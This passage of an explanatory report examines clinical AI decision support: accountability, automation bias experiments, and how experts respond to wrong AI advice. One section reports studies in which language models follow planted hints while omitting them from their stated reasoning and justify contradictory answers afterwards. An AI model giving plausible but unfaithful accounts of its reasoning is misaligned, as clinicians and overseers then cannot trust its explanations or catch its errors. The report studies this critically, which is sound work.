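Some ethicists go further and argue that doctors cannot be responsible for the results of algorithms they do not understand, leaving a *responsibility gap* when the advice is wrong. Durán and Jongsma disagree. They argue that doctors cannot fully explain how MRI scanners work either, yet have enough control to be responsible for using them, including for mistakes the machines cause.

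The comparison is only partly convincing, because a faulty scan often looks faulty to a trained radiologist, while a wrong "low risk" label looks the same as a right one. It is fair to hold clinicians responsible for using a system within its tested limits and for responding to contrary evidence they could reasonably have seen, but much less fair to hold them responsible for missing an error they had no means of detecting.

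If the dashboard rates a patient "high risk" without giving reasons, a nurse who disagrees cannot point to a flaw in the reasoning. If the patient then collapses, the record will show that the nurse overrode a warning. Staff who expect to be judged on that record may find it safer to follow the machine even when they doubt it.

### Reconstructing the machine's output

With a written rule, investigators can enter the recorded inputs and trace why the machine acted. With a learned model, they can reproduce the rating if the hospital kept the inputs and the right software version, but they only get "low risk" again. To learn more, they have to change the inputs, for example by replacing the patient's rising heart rate with a steady one that ends at the same value. If the underlying risk score stays the same, the earlier rise made no difference in this case. If the score falls, the model had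 responded to the rise but given it too little weight.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment for language models. An AI agent edits a prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors. A full investigation cost roughly one to two dollars in computing.

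Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. They gave another AI agent a transcript and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two as cause and effect. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model. For failures that arise naturally, investigators currently have better reason to rerun the model than to read its internal activity.

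Rerunning a case requires the same model, the same settings and the complete input. A vendor can refuse access on grounds of secrecy or may have replaced the model since the accident, which strengthens the case for the activity logs and change records that Ezell and colleagues recommend. Even a successful experiment shows only which changes to the input would have altered the output, not what in the training made the model respond that way. Some behaviour also shifts with trivial changes of wording, for no identifiable reason. Karvonen and colleagues filtered such cases out of their evaluation, but a hospital investigating an accident cannot exclude them.

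### The stated reasons of language models

Language models give reasons in fluent prose, which can make them seem less opaque, but those reasons may not explain the output. A dashboard built on a language model might have told the nurse that the patient's blood pressure and oxygen were normal and the pain was under control. The nurse could have checked each statement and found it true, even though those facts may have had little to do with the rating.

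Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of testing methods, points out that an answer can be correct and its explanation complete even when the stated reasoning did not cause the answer. Marking the explanation against a checklist will not reveal this, so examiners have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

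In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on the reasoning the models gave. They used 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and tied each one to a passage in the question. The researchers then blanked out these passages one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is limited evidence that the stated reasoning was unfaithful, because exam questions often contain several clues to one diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could lose one and still give the same answer. The researchers accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

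In their other main test, whose results are harder to explain away, they added a hint that named a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points, so the hint clearly affected the answers. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of the cases with a wrong hint, while the other two models almost never did. Someone reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen medical arguments for an answer that came largely from it. On a ward, a colleague's mistaken note in the patient's record might have a similar effect, though the study tested only explicit hints.

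In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models, several of them fairly small, to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions. Removing a named concept from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, with a rate of 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. These results could also arise because easy questions contain more redundant clues, and because a model's answers to hard questions are unstable and may change whatever the researchers remove.

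They also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts cited, and they warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. The warning is sensible, but the 9% figure is weak support for it. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it listed overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so the low overlap between models may reflect differences in wording.

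*Reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer, tend to disclose what influenced their answers more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that when a cue in the prompt influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models mentioned it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model.

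A keyword search in Young's study found such mentions in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. This matters for decision support because many products show users only the final answer. The exact rates are uncertain, since three automatic methods of classifying the same responses gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the problem in ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then reversed the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 63% of runs. In one of those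 runs, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might accept it.

Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the share with this kind of contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards yes or no and then justify that answer, but they have not ruled out that word order changes which facts a model recalls.

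Developers have since released successors to most of the models in these studies, so the percentages may not apply to current products. Reviewers should still not accept a model's stated reason as evidence of what caused its output. A nurse who accepted a wrong rating after confirming that every reason on the screen was true would seem to have been careful, but might have checked nothing that affected the rating.

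### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Requiring machines to explain their reasoning perhaps holds them to a stricter standard than doctors apply to anything else in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not sure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also relied on explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. On this view, careful testing protects patients better than a good explanation does, and a hospital that picks a less accurate system because people can follow its reasoning will harm some patients.

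Human colleagues' reasoning is hidden too. An experienced doctor may be unable to say what prompted a judgement, and the doctor's later explanation may be a rationalisation, just as a language model's may be.

Durán and Jongsma defend a version of this view called *computational reliabilism*, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's output if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from comparing its output with known answers and experimental data, robustness tests, its record in use, and expert judgement. They doubt that software that explains an opaque model removes the problem, because that software may be opaque too, and users then need a reason to trust it.

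Durán and Jongsma do not claim that reliable output is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both put the baby's safety first, and the algorithm cannot settle which is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". People commonly fear that opaque algorithms prevent accountability and make bias harder to detect.

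A well-known case from pneumonia care illustrates how hidden reasoning can make errors harder to detect. A neural network that predicted deaths rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care had lowered their death rate. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model whose handling of asthma they could see and correct. The network's prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been an error. A test against past records would have confirmed the prediction without revealing this danger. To find it, somebody had to see what the model had learned or know the ward well enough to guess.

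The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas a test of an algorithm by itself measures only how often its output is right. Patients' outcomes also depend on what people do with that output. In the earlier example, a system with a 5% error rate produced a team error rate of 5.9%, because nurses accepted 80% of its wrong advice and rejected 2% of its right advice. Suppose a system whose reasoning nurses could follow was wrong 7% of the time, but they accepted only 40% of its wrong advice and still rejected 2% of its right advice. The team's error rate would be 0.07 × 0.40 + 0.93 × 0.02, or about 4.7%, so the less accurate system would be safer. Only experiments can show whether real explanations improve people's judgement this much.

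Proven accuracy can be a good reason to adopt an opaque system, as long as it was shown for the people who will use the system and the kinds of patients they will see. It also gives a nurse who followed the system a reasonable defence. It helps an investigator much less, because the investigator already knows that the system is usually right and has to explain why it was wrong this time.

### What the EU AI Act assumes

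The European Union's AI Act requires some understanding from users but is vague about how much. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it performs for particular groups of people and include information that helps explain its output.

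Article 14 requires, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

The Act does not define "interpret". On a modest reading, the nurse interprets "low risk" correctly by knowing what event it forecasts, over what period, and how often and for which patients it is wrong. The maker of an opaque system could supply all of this information. On a more demanding reading, the nurse must also understand why this patient received this label, which is impossible if the model is too complex for anyone to follow. The Act's emphasis on accuracy and limits fits the modest reading better, although its references to explaining output give some support to the demanding one. On either reading, the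 right to override a rating helps only if the nurse can tell which ratings to doubt and has enough time to act on that doubt.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A hospital dashboard that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

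## Experiments on attention and monitoring

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested how often people notice a machine's errors. They give people a machine that is usually right, make it fail at planned moments, and count the failures people catch. Much of the early work concerned aviation, because airlines were shifting more cockpit monitoring to computers.

### Constant and varying reliability

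Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

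After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. They could evidently see a failure when they looked for it, so they missed failures because other tasks competed for their attention. A hospital that tests whether nurses can spot a wrong rating in a quiet room will therefore learn little about whether they would spot one during a night shift full of alarms.

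### Missed events and wrong directives

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether an automated aid causes errors that people would not make without it. They published the experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

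There were 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive on six.

| Events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives, even though an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted each one.

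The aided group still did better overall, gaining about eleven correct responses on the 88 routine events and losing about six on the other twelve. That comparison counts every event equally. If each error on those twelve events had mattered twice as much as an error on a routine event, the aid would have done more harm than good.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, all with the aid, and Skitka tested several precautions. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each directive or telling participants that they must check every directive. Teaching participants about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59 but had no effect on omissions. This is probably because a directive on the screen gives a trained person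 an occasion to check, while nothing on the screen shows when the aid has missed something.

### One explanation for both errors

Researchers at first studied complacency and automation bias separately, treating complacency as poor monitoring and automation bias as a decision-making shortcut in which people use the machine's advice as a rule of thumb. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

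In their model, people pay less attention to the underlying data when the machine has been right for some time, when their workload is heavy, or when they tend to trust technology. While the machine stays right, this does no visible harm, and the lack of problems leads them to pay even less attention. When the machine fails, this inattention can lead to either an omission error or a commission error. People become more careful again if they notice a failure, but someone who has stopped checking the data may not notice it.

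Parasuraman and Manzey discuss evidence that some people who follow wrong advice have looked at the information that contradicts it, but paid too little attention to take it in. If the night nurse had done this, an electronic record that logs which charts staff open would show that the nurse had checked the chart, even though the check had not helped.

People's memories of what they saw are unreliable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but had not actually seen. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more inclined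 to feel accountable.

The review concludes that practice alone does not overcome complacency, that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The last conclusion is a little too strong if "prevent" means "reduce", since Skitka's training reduced commission errors by about a third. The trained students still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

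### Where people look when an AI gives advice

Eye trackers let researchers observe attention more directly. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), Han, Ouyang and colleagues asked 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians, to judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person saw 24 X-rays with AI advice, which was wrong on six of them. Half the participants could open a card that listed which part of the image to inspect and what signs to look for, but gave no further diagnosis.

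When the advice was wrong, people who had the card available moved their gaze between the advice and the image an average of 8.5 times per X-ray, compared with 6.0 for the others. They also looked at the image for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3. But they rejected only 56.5% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 51.2%, and random guessing in a yes-or-no task would reject 50%. Han and colleagues do not claim that the card improved diagnosis. Since nobody judged the X-rays without advice, it is unclear how much the AI's influence and the difficulty of the images each contributed to the errors.

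The study also recorded whether people zoomed in, inspected part of the image closely or opened the card. They accepted wrong advice with none of these checks on 37.5% of occasions when they didn't have the card and 31.0% when they did. These figures and the rejection rates imply that people who did check still accepted the wrong advice about 40% of the time without the card and 33% with it. Some may have looked at the evidence without taking it in, or understood what they saw but misjudged it. Gaze data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

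The way a system marks an image also affects where people look. Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI support in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. According to *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time* (Iversen, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half of them with confirmed cancer. With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues interpret this as a more efficient search. That holds as long as the AI marks the right places, but when it fails to mark a cancer, radiologists spend less time looking at the tissue that contains it.

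Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite effect on how much of the image readers looked at. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lesions and, at least two weeks later, without them. On X-rays where the box was correct, they found the lesion sooner with the boxes but read for 4.9 seconds longer and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Because all three read with the boxes first, part of the difference in reading time may reflect growing familiarity with the task or the images.

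The averages also hide large differences between the three radiologists. One agreed with the display on 95% of all cases and was the fastest reader. On the 12 X-rays where the display missed a lesion and marked nothing else, this radiologist read eight correctly without boxes and two with them. The other two radiologists did slightly better on those 12 when the boxes were on. Twelve images and three readers are too few for a general estimate, but they show how a reassuring average could hide one clinician who has almost stopped searching independently.

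### Checking the answers of language models

Checking a language model's answer often means opening a source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people checked the sources that an AI system linked to. In the paper's own fact-checking experiment, about two-thirds of participants opened every evidence document, and almost everyone opened at least one for each claim. Participants also relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. However, they were there to check facts and the documents were part of the task, so they had more reason to open a source than someone who asks a chatbot a question in the middle of other work.

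Trust in the AI seems to affect who checks its claims. For the same kind of task, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between trusting the AI and following its recommendations (*r* = 0.43). People who trusted it more also used the evidence less (*r* = −0.29), but trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in evidence use. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Checking could also affect trust, because people who find that the documents contradict the AI have good reason to trust it less.

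*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews studies of how people respond to invented answers. Nearly all of these studies measure reliance, but many do not measure doubt or checking. Measuring reliance alone does not distinguish someone who accepts a wrong answer without looking from someone who checks carefully but misreads the source. The review also describes an experiment in which a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on whether people took its diagnostic advice. Skitka's "Verify" prompt was similarly ineffective.

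Fluent, confident-sounding text from language models may make people less attentive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no studies that tested it directly.

Some evidence suggests that the form of assistance matters over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), a public policy article by the psychologist Nicolas Spatola, describes his own research. Continued use of systems that gave direct answers, instead of helping people think a problem through, was associated with greater reliance. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which success reduces attention and so makes a later failure harder to catch. But the article gives no error rates, so it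 is weak evidence for the size of the effect. It also concerns error detection while people are using a system, not a lasting loss of skill.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

If a run of correct answers reduces attention, people may be less likely to catch the remaining errors of a more accurate machine. Suppose a dashboard is wrong about 5% of patients and nurses catch 60% of those errors. The missed errors affect 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of patients. The vendor then reduces the error rate to 3%, but the nurses get used to the dashboard being right and catch only 20% of its errors. The missed errors now affect 0.03 × 0.80 = 2.4% of patients, so the ward is less safe than before.

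This effect has a limit, because nurses cannot accept more wrong ratings than the dashboard produces. If the vendor reduced the error rate below 2%, fewer wrong ratings would get through than before, even if the nurses stopped checking altogether. The danger is therefore greatest with modest improvements, in settings where people used to catch many errors. The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are no more harmful than the old ones.

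Attention can also fail when errors are rare. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. This happens partly because people stop searching sooner. They also become less willing to report a doubtful sign, which can be reasonable when targets are rare.

Suppose a slightly odd reading accompanies 90% of wrong ratings and 5% of right ones. If one rating in ten is wrong, an odd reading means a 67% chance that the rating is wrong. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the chance is less than 2%. A nurse who investigated every odd reading would then waste time in more than 98% of cases, but ignoring them all would miss 90% of the dashboard's errors. The same effect of base rates makes it hard to apply accuracy figures from studies such as Gommers et al. to routine screening, where far fewer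 than half of women have cancer.

Managers may try to maintain attention with rewards, but Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer. In the earlier example of six-minute chart reviews, one label in a hundred was wrong, so a nurse spent ten hours for each wrong label found. If only one in 10,000 were wrong, finding each one would take 1,000 hours, and the reward for catching it would have to be worth that much work.

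Wharton recommends using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know what to check.

### When checking less is reasonable

Calling people complacent implies that they should have checked more. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks cannot watch everything, so even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked, given the failure rate, how serious a miss would be and the demands of the other tasks, and then show that they looked less often.

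The 1993 experiment compared two groups, which does not meet this standard. People whose automation kept changing had more reason to watch it, and people whose automation was steadily good could reasonably spend more time on the tracking and fuel tasks. That choice is harder to defend for people whose automation was steadily poor.

The students' behaviour in Skitka's experiment is harder to explain as a sensible use of time. If they had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick task, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly, and they found the work no easier than the unaided group did. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, judging afterwards that about 18% of its directives had been wrong, three times the true figure. Someone who believes that, and has an accurate gauge on the same screen, should usually look at the gauge. But the students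 took part for course credit and lost nothing by making a mistake, so even a glance may not have seemed worth the effort.

Whether less checking is reasonable depends on the particular case as well as on the system's average accuracy. A nurse may be right to accept most "low risk" labels from a 99% accurate dashboard without checking them, but may be wrong to do so when a patient looks unwell.

### From simulators to the ward

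Much of the evidence for the attentional account comes from students doing several simple tasks at once for an hour or two. A nurse may use the same dashboard for months, which allows much more time for attention to drift but also more time to learn where the system fails. Professional experience changes the size of these effects but does not reliably remove them. The 1993 results suggest that the findings apply better to a nurse with many patients than to a radiologist reading one image without interruption.

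Yet Han's participants had only one task and still accepted nearly half of the wrong advice. Their task also required more interpretation than Skitka's. Skitka's participants could catch an error by looking at the right gauge and seeing whether it was in the red zone, but Han's also had to know what a faint shadow on an X-ray meant.

The machines in these experiments fail often because researchers need to observe enough failures to analyze. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12% of events, and Han's AI was wrong on 25% of X-rays. Researchers would have to record about 50,000 decisions to observe 50 failures of a system that is wrong once in a thousand decisions. They therefore have to extrapolate from laboratory results to very reliable systems. If the prevalence effect applies to AI errors as it does to other rare targets, people will catch a smaller share of these systems' errors than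 the experiments suggest.

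## Experiments on wrong advice and the user's expertise

A clinician needs to know what disease looks like to doubt an AI's reading of an X-ray, so experts should be harder to mislead than beginners. They usually are, but in some experiments experienced doctors still answered incorrectly in most of the cases where the advice was wrong.

### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions came from a simulated AI, which let the researchers choose which 12 would be wrong.

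When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right but more than doubled accuracy when it was wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would conclude that inexperienced radiologists using the AI were nearly as good as very experienced ones.

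The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings made without AI, according to the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging, so it is unclear how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misread anyway. The AI was also wrong on nearly one image in four, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. This gave the radiologists more chances to notice that it was unreliable than they would have in practice.

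### Doctors reading eardrums

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) tested people's diagnoses first without advice and then with it. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students, trainee GPs and GPs in Sweden. Participants had 30 seconds per photograph to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had invented these probabilities, and for three photographs they pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Nobody told the participants how accurate the advice was.

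Right advice raised average accuracy from 67% to 83%, while wrong advice lowered it from 41% to 25%. Among the most experienced physicians, those with at least 11 years of clinical work, accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36%, which is close to what guessing among three options would give. This was the largest drop of any group in percentage points, and it contradicts Hedman and colleagues' conclusion that the most experienced physicians were not misled.

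The conclusion seems to rest on a ratio. The researchers took the cases in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, and divided the number that ended in a wrong answer by the number that ended in a right one. They took a ratio above 1 to mean that the AI was misleading people. The most experienced group scored 0.9, which means they still gave up about 47% of their correct answers in these cases.

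Converting the published ratios into percentages gives a clearer picture of what experience did:

| Clinical experience | Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 48% | 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 50% | 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 57% | 52% |
| 11 years or more | 60% | 47% |

The most experienced doctors made better use of right advice and resisted wrong advice more often. If they had simply trusted the AI less, they would have followed right advice less often too. Medical students, by contrast, changed their minds more readily after wrong advice than after right advice.

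These percentages are approximate. The underlying counts imply that participants were right 78% of the time when the AI was right, but the paper reports 83% elsewhere, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the exact values. The three photographs with wrong advice were also hard, and people give up an answer more easily when they are unsure of it. Wrong advice does not explain all the switching, since participants abandoned about 9% of their correct answers even when the AI agreed with them.

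### False alarms and missed disease

Expertise may protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

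The false alarms included harmless variants in the shape of an artery. A very experienced reader has seen many of these and can recognise one as soon as the AI points to it, so the false alarm draws the expert's attention to the evidence that it is wrong.

When the AI misses disease, the reader has no flagged finding to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. They also spent less time looking at the images, which gives experts less chance to use their knowledge. Still, the two studies involved different tasks, and the aneurysm study had only three readers at each level of experience, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

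### A small study of autism referrals

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest difference between experts and beginners, but its evidence is among the weakest. In the study, 21 clinicians and medical trainees decided whether children needed an autism evaluation. Each read four real case records, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis.

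When the software was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0% of the time, while fully trained clinicians did so 66.67% of the time. When it was right, trainees were correct 68.75% of the time and trained clinicians were correct 56.25% of the time. Leroy and colleagues think this suggests that training protects people from bad advice but can also make them too sceptical of good advice.

The numbers are too small to support much of this. The 0% comes from four decisions and the 66.67% from six. When the advice was right, the gap between 68.75% and 56.25% was two decisions out of 16. Just two cases had wrong advice, and in one of them the researchers had accidentally left a sentence saying that the child had autism. Even so, only two of the six people who saw that case with the software's wrong suggestion got it right.

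Larger studies suggest that beginners are more likely to follow wrong advice. Leroy and colleagues cite research on wound diagnosis in which certified training and experience as a physician made people less likely to agree with wrong AI advice, though some still did. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy well below its unaided level. According to the review, right advice made a correct decision ten times as probable. That must refer to odds, because probability cannot rise tenfold if people are right more than 10% of the time unaided.

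### Doctors advised by language models

Doctors working through a written case have more time to reason than those judging an eardrum in half a minute, and they can ask a language model follow-up questions. *Trust or Verify?*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), tested whether doctors who had studied AI would still follow its mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into one group's suggestions, while the other group's contained no errors.

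The physicians offered flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those who never looked at a flawed suggestion could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

Because both groups had AI, the trial does not show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. It also cannot show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it.

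In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 50 US physicians advice from GPT-4 without planting any errors in it. The physicians watched an actor describe chest discomfort, looked at a heart tracing and answered four questions. After each answer, they saw GPT-4's advice or could question the model themselves, and they could then change their answer. Half saw a white man play the patient and half saw a Black woman. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second.

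Much of the gain came from one question that nearly all the physicians had initially got wrong. Only 12% had chosen the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% had chosen a stress test within two or three days. The physicians were therefore willing to change a professional judgement when the AI disagreed, which helped them in this case.

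The same willingness could have hurt the physicians if the advice had been wrong. When the researchers repeated the question in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. That answer could have confirmed some physicians' original mistake and led others to abandon a correct answer. The trial tested good advice, but it also indicates how much the benefit depended on the version of the model.

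### Rejecting good advice

People can also make errors by ignoring an AI that is right. In the eardrum study, there were 1,530 cases in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Their final answer was correct in 784 of these cases and wrong in 746. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 174 cases where the AI was wrong. Under-reliance thus accounted for about four times as many errors as abandoning a correct answer after wrong advice, largely because the AI was right on 18 of the 21 photographs.

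The participants were not necessarily unreasonable. Someone who knows that the AI is right 86% of the time and doctors 64% of the time should usually follow the AI. But the participants knew neither figure. They could judge the advice only by comparing it with their own opinion, which does not help much when that opinion is wrong.

Doctors may also fail to benefit from a language model that could have helped them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model scored 92% by itself.

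Experience does not obviously explain this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the participants as 26 attending physicians and 24 residents (doctors still in specialist training). The scores do not show whether these doctors saw the right diagnosis and rejected it or never asked a question that would have produced it. Only rejecting it would be under-reliance. A doctor who uses a language model like a search engine, asking about one symptom at a time, may never get a diagnosis based on the whole case.

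### Comparing the team with its better half

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce performance.

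The eardrum study fits this pattern. Participants averaged 64% without advice and 75% with it, while the AI scored 86%. Even the most experienced group reached only 80% with advice, so every group would have done better by copying the AI's answer each time. The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues also fits, except that access to the AI barely improved the physicians' scores. In their later paper, they mention another trial, on treatment decisions, in which a language model improved physicians' performance but the physicians still did no better than the model alone.

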